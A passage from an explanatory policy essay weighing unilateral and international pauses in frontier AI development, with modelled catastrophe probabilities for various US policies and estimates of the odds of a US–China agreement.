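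An agreement that stops everyone would preserve the American lead, at least while it lasted. A country that stops alone is less sure to keep its lead, but the AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It adds that a slower American industry would give Chinese developers less to copy. It also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so if they rushed to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. By slowing down while they improved their security, they might end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

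In Gan's model, if the leader pauses for the full three years while the follower cheats from the first day, the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is much slower. The result would be little reassurance if the follower could use its temporary lead to win a war or sabotage the leader.

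China may also be less eager to race than American politicians assume. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers are aiming for AI that helps manufacturing, health care and other industries, rather than for artificial general intelligence. They could change their aims if they came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Backlash

A government that stops AI development too early, or for reasons the public doesn't understand, could make a later and more important delay impossible. Suppose a president halted development for a year under emergency powers and nothing bad happened. Supporters would say the halt had worked, but opponents would say there had never been any danger, and the next president might promise never to halt development again.

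This fear is realistic. Several readers of the AI Futures Project's August proposal already objected that it trusted the government with too much power, and one said that officials had lost a lot of trust during the Covid pandemic. A government can reduce the risk by starting with measures that cost little, such as the project's suggestion that companies devote 5% of their compute to published safety research. It could also announce in advance what evidence would lead to a full stop, so that the decision would look less arbitrary.

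Waiting for public support is also risky because, if a disaster came first, legislators might rush through a badly designed ban that stopped safety research along with everything else.

### Less careful developers

A company that stops alone may lose its customers, staff and influence to others who take more risks. Carlsmith replies that such a company could still do safety research and publish it, perhaps more than before. This would help only if the remaining developers used the results. Restrictions in one country could also send investment abroad. But companies can't easily move the huge data centres that advanced AI needs, and only a few firms can make the chips or the machines that produce them.

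Gan compares several policies that a leading country might adopt while a less careful follower keeps racing. The middle column assumes that the danger ends when either country reaches the final milestone, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. In the last column, the other country continues until it gets there too:

| Leading country's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
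|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% | 99% |
| Stop for 12 months and move the compute to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Stop for 12 months and use all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Use only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Limit the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies make the leader's development safer but the world more dangerous. Both slow the leader most when its models are nearly at their most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two very dangerous programmes then run side by side, one with weak safety research. An early pause or a steady slowdown avoids much of this. A legislator should therefore ask what foreign developers would be doing at each stage, even if a policy looks excellent when applied to American companies alone.

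The final column shows that a country acting alone can make its own AI much safer and still suffer a catastrophe that somebody else causes, unless the first superintelligence protects everyone. Sharing safety research would help. If the follower adopted half of what the leader learned, the chance of catastrophe after the 12-month pause with safety research would fall from 94% to 47%.

### The odds of an agreement

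Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Its designers have little reason to understate its prospects, but the estimate could still be too high or too low, because nobody has negotiated a comparable agreement.

The nearest precedents are mixed. One sceptical reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that the United States created its agency for on-site nuclear inspections only in 1988, after decades of negotiation. By then everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do, and Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the Second World War. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were nearly enemies before the war, yet their staffs worked together constantly to win it. They did so without much trust, even while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.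 But the two countries were already fighting the same enemy, whereas American and Chinese leaders would have to cooperate against a danger that many of them don't yet believe in.

Governments can prepare without first agreeing to stop. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to develop joint guidelines and verification methods. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Regulating first would reduce the American lead, but it would give Chinese leaders a reason to think the United States would not exploit their restraint.

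An agreement can be worth working on even if it is unlikely to be reached. Carlsmith notes that the value of the work depends on how much it changes the odds and how much good the agreement would do. Greenblatt's 2026 estimates put the risk of AI takeover 26 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, which resembles the present situation. If he is right, each percentage point added to the chance of adopting Plan A lowers the risk by about a quarter of a point. Raising that chance from 10% to about 23% would lower the risk by roughly 3.5 points, as much as a one-year delay does in the four-problem example. A one-year domestic slowdown that persuaded China to negotiate could therefore do as much good by making a treaty more likely as by the delay itself.
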